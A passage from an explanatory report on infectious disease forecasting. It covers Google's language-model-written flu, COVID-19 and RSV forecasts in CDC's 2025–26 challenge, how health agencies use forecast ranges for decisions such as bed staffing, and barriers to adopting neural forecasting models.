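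The judge matters most for the ensemble. If every program ends up forecasting the same trend line, combining them adds little, because they will all miss the same turning points. In the earlier COVID-19 study, people read the code to check that it followed the instructions. An automated judge can check far more programs, but a program can follow a theory faithfully and still forecast badly.

### The live season

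Google began submitting flu forecasts when the 2025–26 challenge opened in November. Late in the year, it also joined CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections mainly in infants and older people. It combined several machine-written models for each disease into an ensemble. The RSV hub was new, so there was much less past data to learn from.

Martinson and colleagues report that these ensembles "consistently matched or outperformed" CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report that Google's forecasts had the best average score of the season for each disease. Their chart sets CDC's ensemble at a relative WIS of 1, where evaluators normally put the "same as last week" baseline, so a value just below 1 is a much stronger result there than in a FluSight table.

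The independence of the scoring varied by disease. According to Google Research (2026), RSV had no public leaderboard, so the evidence for that disease came from the company's own analysis. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts, runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. He was also a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. This conflict of interest is mild because the submissions and hospital counts are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

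CDC also scored the flu forecasts itself, without Google's involvement, and published the results on 30 September 2026. Shamsi, who leads Google's forecasting work with several others, announced the same day that Google's entry had placed first. It finished ahead of CDC's ensemble, which included Google's forecasts. CDC had listed an entry called Google_SAI-FluEns among the contributors in February 2026. The agency had therefore adopted Google's system in the weaker sense, as one of several dozen contributors, before it knew how well the system would do.

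Neither of Google's two posts from the spring gives the coverage of its intervals. This matters because InfluPaint came first the year before even though its 90% intervals missed nearly half of the outcomes. WIS rewards good ranges, so a model that beats CDC's ensemble for three diseases probably has reasonable ones, but a ranking alone can't confirm it.

### Whether a neural network won

In the system behind Shamsi's headline, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, a language model wrote programs, and those programs made the forecasts. The language model is a neural network, but the programs it writes can be neural networks, sets of decision trees or ten-line regressions, so the headline doesn't show that a neural forecaster won.

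Most of the evidence points to simpler kinds of model. In the COVID-19 study, the two models most common in successful hybrids were an average of past seasons and a statistical model of recent trends. Others used gradient-boosted trees, the method behind Flusion. One of Google's flu entries is named for boosted quantile regression. At least one of the COVID-19 models was a neural network. The University of Virginia post describes it as a graph neural network, which passes information between linked places, in this case states. Another program simulated thousands of possible futures, some with new variants, to get a better range.

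The spring posts describe a neural network Google built to measure carbon dioxide, but they don't mention any neural networks among the flu models. First place in 2025–26 is therefore a success for automated model-building, and neural forecasting would deserve credit only if a breakdown of the winning ensemble showed that neural networks had improved it.

The result bears indirectly on the usual explanation for slow adoption. ERA's programs had to produce 23 quantiles to be scored, and the language model had no evident difficulty writing code that did this. Whatever made uncertainty estimates hard to add in 2015, a team that can describe the task and supply the data can now have a computer try hundreds of ways to add them.

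### What outsiders could check

| | Google Flu Trends | Google's 2025–26 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimated | ILI rate for the current week | Hospital admissions for the current week and the next three |
| Form | One number | 23 quantiles |
| Method | Regression on search queries | Ensemble of programs written by a language model |
| Rivals on the same task | None in a common format | 38 other models scored by CDC |
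| When outsiders could check the numbers | Within about two weeks | Within days for the current week, about a month for the furthest |
| When outsiders could check the method | Never fully, because Google kept its 45 queries secret | In part, through published code and the 2025 paper |

Both systems were fairly opaque, but outsiders could check their numbers soon after publication. Anyone could compare Flu Trends with CDC's figures, and by early 2013 people had, though no one was responsible for doing so. The estimates ran too high for well over a year before the error became news. In FluSight, a model that overestimated admissions week after week would fall in the rankings, which every other team could see.

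Google's secrecy about the queries made the diagnosis harder. Lazer and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Flu Trends model, and even the few example queries Google had published did not seem to match its output. ERA is more open, though not fully. Google released the programs ERA had written and later a general version of the search procedure. One referee for *Nature* thought the code was sufficient to apply the method to new problems, while another called the release inadequate because it left out the prompts, the scoring set-up and other parts needed to repeat the experiments.

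An agency can judge the quality of the forecasts better from the live record than from the code, because Google submitted them before the outcomes occurred and CDC scored them by the same rules as everyone else's. The code is more useful for working out why the system did well and whether it will keep doing so. Flu Trends also had an excellent record at first, but its formula stopped working when people's searches changed.

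### One season's evidence

A full set of flu forecasts for the season contains more than 5,000 predictions, but they all come from one winter. The same wave reached most states within a few weeks, so a model that happened to suit that wave would have done well nearly everywhere. The winter did provide more than one test, since influenza A peaked in late December and influenza B in March (IZ Summit Partners, 2026). Good results on COVID-19 and RSV also make luck a less likely explanation, although all three results come from the same method and team.

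Google's entry is the fourth different winner in four seasons, so its chance of coming first again in 2026–27 is probably well below half, even if it is a very good system.

Google won in what appears to have been its first season, although Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in the challenge tend to do better. But Google's team included Reich, whose group has entered for years, and its system could start from methods that other teams had spent a decade developing.

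An ordinary model keeps roughly the same structure from year to year, so its past coverage is some evidence of how reliable its future ranges will be. If Google runs the search again on new data for the next season, it may submit an entirely new set of programs, and an agency would then have to trust the procedure that produced them. Establishing that trust takes more seasons, because each winter gives only one result for the whole procedure, however many programs it writes.

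## How health agencies use forecasts and what a missing range costs them

A high rank in FluSight helps the public only if officials act on the forecasts, and researchers have recorded little about whether they do. Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, list the uses they could document after six seasons of the challenge. CDC included the forecasts in its talking points for partners, its weekly summaries for its own leaders, and its public messages about the timing of the flu season. It also emailed them to state and local officials every week and discussed them on monthly calls. The paper mentions hospital staffing, antiviral treatment and school closures only as areas where forecasts could help. Lutz and colleagues, most of whom worked for CDC or for state and local health departments, add that no quantifiable data existed on what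 the recipients did with the forecasts.

Doms, Kramer and Shaman (2018), in *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling in Public Health*, surveyed members of three national public health organisations in 2015. Of the 39 who responded, 18 used models in their work, 25 knew that flu forecasts existed, and eight talked directly with people who built models. People who answer a survey about forecasting probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the true shares were likely lower.

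In March 2024 measles broke out in a Chicago shelter that housed more than 1,400 migrants, and the CDC's forecasting centre adapted a model of measles infection and recovery for the city. According to Undark's *The Elusive Goal of Nationwide Disease Prediction* (2025), the model predicted 57 to 65 cases after a couple of weeks of updates, and 57 occurred. The forecast didn't change the city's control measures, because vaccination and screening were already under way, but the health department used it to plan staffing and to tell hospitals, schools and housing officials how long the outbreak was expected to last.

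*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) collected similar accounts from the COVID-19 pandemic through a survey of 143 people in 46 countries and 13 interviews. In Iceland, projections from a university team helped officials justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. Officials in Madagascar used daily forecasts to adjust ambulance deployment, and those in Malawi used forecasts to choose sites for treatment centres. These accounts were given years later, mostly by people who viewed modelling favourably, but they show that forecasts affected the use of beds and vehicles as well as public communication.

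### Choosing how many beds to staff

Staffing too many hospital beds wastes nurses' shifts, while staffing too few leaves patients without care. Suppose a missing bed does 19 times as much harm as an unused one. Staffing one more bed then does 1 unit of harm if it stays empty and prevents 19 if a patient needs it, so the planner should keep adding beds as long as the chance of needing the next one is above 1 in 20. This means staffing for the 95% quantile of forecast demand.

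Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) give the general formula in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. If each bed costs c and each patient without a bed causes a loss of L, the best number of beds is the forecast's quantile at level 1 − c/L. Here c is 1 and L is 20, because the net harm of 19 from a missing bed already subtracts the 1 saved by not providing it, so the level is 0.95.

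The table applies this to the three forecasts from the first section, which all have a median of 500 admissions. A's 90% interval is 480–520, B's is 350–700, and C is a point forecast. For simplicity, each admission needs one bed. Losses are in units of one unused bed.

| Forecast | Beds staffed | Loss if 640 patients come | Loss if 505 patients come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 2,280 | 15 |
| B | 700 | 60 | 195 |
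| C | 500 | 2,660 | 95 |
| C plus a 20% margin | 600 | 760 | 95 |

Using the overconfident forecast A instead of B saves the planner 180 in a quiet week but costs an extra 2,220 in a surge, so A needs more than 12 quiet weeks for every surge to break even. Under the WIS, the usual score, it needed only six or seven. The planner's costs therefore penalize overconfidence about twice as heavily as the WIS does.

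An experienced manager who gets a forecast of 500 with no range will not staff exactly 500. As the last row shows, adding a fixed 20% margin removes most of the loss in a surge. Hospitals and health departments already do something like this. Makkuni and Joshi (2026) write in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* that resource decisions often rely on ad hoc adjustments or expert judgement on top of a trend forecast. But a fixed margin is the same in a calm October as in late December, when the uncertainty is far larger, and nobody can check it afterwards the way an evaluator checks a range's coverage.

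A missing range does more harm when planning too low is much worse than planning too high, or the reverse. If an unused bed were as bad as a missing one, the planner's best choice would be the median, which is 500 beds in all three forecasts, so a missing range would do no harm. A public message that flu is on the rise is closer to this case than bed planning is.

A range that is too narrow changes a planner's decision without the planner knowing. In 2024–25, the actual value exceeded InfluPaint's 95% quantile about one time in four, instead of the expected one in twenty. A planner who trusted that quantile would have staffed as if a missing bed were only about three times as bad as an unused one, rather than 19 times.

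Hospitals also have to treat flu, COVID-19 and RSV patients at the same time, and the ranges for separate diseases can't simply be added as point forecasts can. Suppose each disease is forecast to fill 200 beds, with a standard deviation of 50, and the three vary independently. Each 95% quantile is 282 beds, and the three add up to 847. But the three are unlikely to be unusually high together, so the 95% quantile of the total is only 742. A planner who added the three would staff about 100 beds too many. If the diseases tend to surge together, the correct figure is between 742 and 847. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) avoids this problem by forecasting the combined hospital burden directly, but only as a single number. The paper lists calibrated intervals and links to bed and staffing triggers as future work.

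### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

Gerding and colleagues looked for studies that scored disease forecasts by how officials used them, and found none that made the connection explicit. So they built a score around the decision of how to divide a limited supply among several places.

The best division gives every place the same chance of having enough beds. If one region has a 10% chance of running short and another has a 2% chance, moving a bed from the second to the first reduces the expected shortage, and this holds until the two chances are equal. Suppose forecast A is for one region, forecast B is for another, and the planner has 1,220 beds. Giving each region its 95% quantile, 520 and 700, uses them all. A planner with only a point forecast of 500 for each region would have no reason to treat them differently and would give each 610. If 505 patients then come in the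 first region and 640 in the second, the split based on quantiles covers both regions, while the equal split leaves the second region 30 beds short and 105 beds empty in the first.

The allocation score is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided, so the two planners score 0 and 30. A forecast scores well if it gets the proportions between places right. In one of Gerding and colleagues' examples, doubling the expected need in both places doesn't change how supplies are divided, so the score stays the same.

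They tested it on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave, in the winter of 2021–22. The task was to distribute 15,000 units of an unnamed supply among the states two weeks ahead. The table compares the allocation score with the average WIS across states, for the forecasts of 3 January 2022 and for 13 weeks combined. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Method | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 13 weeks | Allocation score, 13 weeks |
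|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensemble | 159 | 873 | 70 | 389 |
| Shares by population, no forecast | – | 865 | – | 464 |
| CU-select | 133 | 669 | 81 | 502 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 129 | 1,540 | 67 | 526 |
| "Same as last week" baseline | 170 | 1,175 | 93 | 594 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 | 112 | 643 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 995 | 155 | 1,473 |

In the single week, WIS and the allocation score disagree sharply. JHUAPL-Bucky was closer to the true count in many states, and its wider ranges contained more of the outcomes. But following its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select generally forecast too few admissions but had the best allocation score because it better identified which states would need the most. Over 13 weeks, the scores mostly agree, and the same four models do best on both. WIS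 is therefore a reasonable guide to which models help with this decision over a season, but a poor one for a given week.

The second row shows that no individual model did better over the 13 weeks than dividing the supplies by population, which needs only a census table. Only the Hub's main ensemble did. All of these models gave ranges, so an official would have had a sensible reason, unrelated to missing uncertainty, to ignore the forecasts and divide the supplies by population.

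The exercise was hypothetical and covered one wave. The forecasters did not know they would be scored this way, and Gerding and colleagues had to construct full probability distributions from the submitted quantiles. The score also does not account for fairness, and it does not apply to vaccines because they change the number of people who fall ill.

### Ranges and trust

Some communicators worry that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested this in the spring of 2020. In the first, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. A third saw only that figure, a third also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and the rest also saw a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain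 and could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The range did not significantly affect trust in the people who produced the number, but the vague sentence lowered that trust by 0.12.

The second experiment is closer to forecasting. Some of its 2,309 British participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081, and others read an estimate for the week just past. Trust was similar for the two versions. Averaged over both, people rated their trust in the number at 4.23 with a range, 4.12 without one and 3.76 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Kerr and colleagues note that their results agree with *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and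 numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reported four similar experiments on other subjects and a fifth on the BBC News website.

An agency that has only a single number from a neural forecast and wants to be honest about the uncertainty can do little more than add "this could be higher or lower". That wording reduces trust the most, whereas a numerical range reduces it little or not at all.

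*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) found, in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could erode trust in some contexts. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but this gain could shrink or turn into a loss when the projections were later reversed. The experiments measured what people said after reading a short text, not whether they acted on a forecast over a whole winter.

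People who advised on COVID-19 policy were much more likely to value a range if they worked in high-income countries. Christen and colleagues asked what gave respondents confidence in a forecast, and 18 of 25 people in high-income countries included explicit uncertainty, compared with 3 of 13 in low-income ones. Even in high-income countries, it came second to knowing the modellers' previous work. The samples are very small, and they recruited largely through modelling networks, which probably inflates the interest in statistics.

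Their interviewees also said that the decision was often a yes or no, such as whether to order more tests. One official in Iceland said that decision-makers wanted to know if things would become twice as bad, become half as bad or stay about the same. The range is still necessary, because somebody has to turn the forecast into a yes or a no. In the bed example, that person needs the 95% quantile, even if the hospital's director only hears "staff 700".

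Very few studies isolate what officials do when a forecast's range proves wrong. The clearest case is still CDC's withdrawal of its COVID-19 case forecasts after actual case counts repeatedly fell outside the forecast intervals. People in local health departments still remember bad forecasts. Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, interviewed 23 staff of state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Some had found COVID-19 models too inaccurate or inconsistent to use, and the scepticism had spread to modelling in general. One state official thought policymakers were right not to trust forecasts much, because "they're still not very good, at least on the COVID forecasting side". The interviewees were complaining about wrong predictions, and their accounts don't show whether honest, wider ranges would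 have protected the models' reputation.

### Staff, law, explanations and "what if"

Agencies have many other reasons to be slow to adopt neural networks, but most of these apply to any forecasting model. A barrier can explain why neural networks lag behind other methods only if it hinders neural networks more.

Crouch and colleagues' interviewees spoke most plainly about staff and money. One state official described counties whose whole health department is half of one nurse's job. Some rural departments still received case reports through a digital fax portal. An epidemiologist said government workers can build models but have competing priorities. The local public health workforce in the United States shrank by about 16% between 2008 and 2019. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) describes further cuts, which moved resources from long-term work such as data collection to immediate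 needs.

A department with this shortage will not train a neural network or run a mechanistic simulation, and it does not need to, because CDC publishes combined forecasts for every state. The shortage explains why few local agencies run their own models. It is a bigger obstacle for neural networks that need upkeep, and Makkuni and Joshi warn that many machine-learning methods need hand-built data preparation and tuning that health departments may not have the resources for. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since a state could rent the one graphics card that a network like InfluPaint needs.

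Agencies can also have their own staff make forecasts at no extra cost instead of using a model. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* describes an exercise in which public health officials forecast two features of a season about as well as a conventional computer model.

Legal responsibility is harder to assess. In *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues include accountability among the issues that AI raises for epidemiology, and a health officer may not want to defend a network's forecast after a bad winter. But the legal problems that Crouch and colleagues heard about concerned data sharing. One state department interprets the law so conservatively that it often can't share anything below state level, and a local epidemiologist could not give outsiders any count below 11. Such rules hurt neural networks more than simpler models, because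 networks need more data.

The objection that nobody can explain a network's forecast is specific to machine learning. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Keshavamurthy, Pazdernik and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of three reasons why machine learning models fall short in operational use. The other two are that the models need heavy computing and that most of them do not estimate their uncertainty unless somebody adds a method for it.

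Their own system shows that ready-made software can now solve part of this problem. They forecast six diseases that people catch from animals, such as Q fever and brucellosis, with nine types of model. The statistical models routinely gave prediction intervals, and a standard software library produced them for the neural networks through quantile regression, the method behind Flusion's ranges. Another technique estimated how much each input had raised or lowered a forecast. Officials can use these estimates to see which inputs the network relied on, but not to learn how the disease is spreading.

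CDC has included neural and machine-written forecasts in its ensembles despite their opacity, and nobody has to defend any one model there. An agency that relied on a single network would have to defend it, and Christen and colleagues' results suggest that access to the modellers and transparent assumptions might help. In high-income countries, 68% of respondents said that direct contact with the modellers gave them confidence, and the same share named transparent assumptions.

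The best-justified barrier to adoption is that officials often want to know what would happen if they intervened, which a forecast does not show. Christen and colleagues' respondents mentioned the projected effect of interventions more often than any other measure, at 65%, just ahead of the size or timing of the peak. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes forecasts as extrapolations that hold under the model's assumed conditions, and notes that a model can forecast accurately for a few weeks even if its representation of the epidemic is wrong.

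A mechanistic model can estimate what would happen if a state vaccinated earlier, because the number of people each infected person infects is proportional to the share of people still susceptible. If that number would be 1.5 in a population with no immunity and 80% are susceptible, it is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. A campaign that makes another 15% of the population immune before the season lowers it to 0.975, and the outbreak shrinks. The estimate could be wrong, since it depends on the assumed 1.5 and on how well the vaccine works.

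A network trained on past admissions has no input for vaccination. Adding vaccine doses as an input could even make things worse, because Americans get their flu shots in autumn, just before admissions rise, and the network might learn that more vaccination goes with more flu. Avoiding this would take data from winters in which the timing of vaccination varied for reasons unrelated to the flu, and data exist for only a few winters in total.

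After its measles outbreak, Chicago's health department received simulations of what might have happened without mass vaccination or active searching for cases. The simulated outbreaks lasted seven weeks longer and had more than four times as many infections. Undark reports that several modellers see such comparisons as a way to defend public health spending against sceptics. Crouch and colleagues' interviewees said the scenarios should include only measures the agency can take. A simulation of mask rules, for example, is useless to a county that is not allowed to impose them.

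Statistical models face the same barrier as neural networks, but mechanistic models don't. Neither ARIMA nor Flusion can estimate what earlier vaccination would do, yet statistical models have been a mainstay of FluSight since it began. An agency that needs only a forecast of next week's admissions loses nothing by using a neural network. An agency that needs both forecasts and comparisons of policies, but can fund only one modelling team, has a good reason to hire people who build mechanistic models.

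### What agencies run now

CDC's largest investment in this area is Insight Net, which its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics set up in 2023. It links 13 groups of researchers with health departments and hospitals, has participants in 24 states, and can spend up to $262 million. Its purpose is to make disease forecasting a routine service, like the National Weather Service, so that officials get used to forecasts before an emergency. Undark's account of the network focuses more on data and working relationships than on new kinds of models.

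The Massachusetts health department's dashboards lagged because hospitals reported late, and university modellers estimated the missing figures for the most recent weeks. A team at Northeastern University found that movement data from about 82,000 mobile phones let it forecast hospital admissions in greater Boston accurately three weeks ahead instead of two. Hospitals try to run at about 90% of capacity, so the extra week helps them schedule staff and operations. The Boston television station WBZ began showing disease forecasts with the weather, then skipped several weeks in spring when there was little to report.

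In early October 2026, CDC opened a public website that forecasts respiratory viruses in more local detail than its earlier tools did. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the site uses epidemic trend estimates, which gauge whether infections are growing or shrinking. CDC says it identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches for states, and up to a week and a half earlier for communities. WSB-TV's report doesn't mention neural networks or give a false alarm rate, which a hospital would need to know before cancelling operations because of an early signal.

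The six flu centres in CDC's new Network of Influenza Modeling and Forecasting Centers followed a month later. *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes one of them, COMPASS, which has a five-year agreement with CDC and is led by Lauren Ancel Meyers of the University of Texas at Austin. Most of its plans concern mechanistic modelling of several strains circulating at once, immunity that rises and fades, and the timing of vaccines and antivirals. The team will also rehearse responses to a flu pandemic by simulating different strategies.

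The team will use AI in an exploratory way, to look for overlooked patterns in flu data, and may build hybrids in which a learned component adjusts the forecast of a transmission model while keeping the model's rules. Such a hybrid could answer "what if" questions to the extent that its transmission model is right. Morris's attempts at the same combination show that the learned component can also hide errors in the transmission model.

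Until 2025, New Zealand could not forecast seasonal respiratory disease in real time. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 weekly reports that an Australian and New Zealand consortium sent that winter to the Ministry of Health and to Health New Zealand, the national health service. The reports covered COVID-19, flu and RSV. Each gave the current growth rate and the probability that cases were rising, and the later ones added forecasts for the next 28 days.

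One model fitted a smooth curve to the counts, and the other used the renewal equation with a reproduction number that drifts over time. Neither was a neural network. The flu and RSV data came from four Auckland hospitals and went back less than a year, so a neural network would have had almost nothing to learn from.

The ranges were too wide, whereas most American ones were too narrow. The 95% intervals contained between 97.7% and 99.6% of outcomes, depending on the disease, and those for RSV nearly always included zero. A planner who fears a shortage of beds much more than empty ones would prefer this error, but an interval that starts at zero is little help in deciding whether to open a ward. The estimates for late July also showed the COVID-19 epidemic fading faster than it was, because late reports left many of the latest case counts too low, and hospitals and laboratories revised them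 upwards a week later.

The reports stopped on 3 October, before most of an unusual late flu wave caused by a new variant. For later seasons, the consortium plans to correct for late reporting and collect forecasts from more models for an ensemble. Neural forecasts became part of CDC's ensemble in the same way.
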